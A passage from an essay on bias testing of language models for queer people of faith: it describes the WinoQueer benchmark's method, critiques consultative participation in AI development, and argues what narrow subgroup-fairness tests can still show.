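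3. They sorted the responses by identity, read all of them, and picked out the most common harms.
4. They put these harms into sentences and paired each one with a version about straight or cisgender people, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". This produced 45,540 pairs.
5. For each pair, they checked which sentence a model found more probable. A model with no bias would choose the stereotype half the time.

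Most of the models Felkner and colleagues tested, which are now old, showed considerable bias. Further training on tweets about LGBTQ+ issues reduced it more than further training on news articles did. The researchers attribute this to the tweets coming from the LGBTQ+ community. But they found the tweets by searching for hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation, so people outside that community probably wrote some of them.

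The survey let people describe harms that researchers might not have thought of. But the optional background questions covered race, age and country but not religion, so nobody can tell which harms religious respondents reported. The third step also picked the most common harms. If only a few respondents said that other queer people had mocked their faith, that harm could have dropped out, just as a minority's answer disappears when a developer keeps only the most common one.

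Participants also had no say in what happened after the survey. Peter and Devlin find the same limit in five larger or more recent projects, including PRISM, and class them all as "consultative". Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its models. It acknowledged that their list overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of the principles they had voted for. Peter and Devlin warn of "participation-washing", in which a company looks inclusive while using people as cheap labour. They add that paid raters tend to give the answers they think their employer wants. That weakens the case for recruiting more queer religious raters, who might hide their real preferences to keep the work.

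The WinoQueer method would need only small changes to suit queer people of faith. Researchers could ask participants what harms they have faced because of their faith and sexuality combined, recruit through anonymous online groups as well as affirming congregations, and keep even the rare harms. To give participants real power, a developer would also have to let them choose which groups the test covers and what counts as a pass, and agree not to release a model that fails.

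### What a narrow test can still show

None of these critics wants to abolish statistical comparisons. Ovalle and colleagues say they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and Kong calls equal treatment of intersectional subgroups a step forward. Himmelreich and colleagues, who designed the optimist's and pessimist's measures, accept in turn that intersectionality probably requires much more than estimating how well a model performs, which is all their measures try to do.

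The best argument for such narrow tests is the face recognition study that Kong relies on. Ovalle and colleagues point out that it compares subgroups and isn't about intersectionality in the full sense. Yet it found that some programs misjudged about a third of Black women's faces, which anyone could see was a failure without a theory of oppression. Without those numbers, the companies could have ignored Kong's later questions about who collected the photos much more easily. Crenshaw also wanted numbers, and asked the Los Angeles police for them.

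Failing a test like this is stronger evidence than passing it. If a chatbot gave unhelpful advice to queer believers twice as often as to other users, in a large enough sample, its developer would know that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the data, the raters or the company's own rules about religion. If the rates were equal, the developer would know only that, by its chosen measure, the chatbot did equally well for the queer believers who had been willing to identify themselves.
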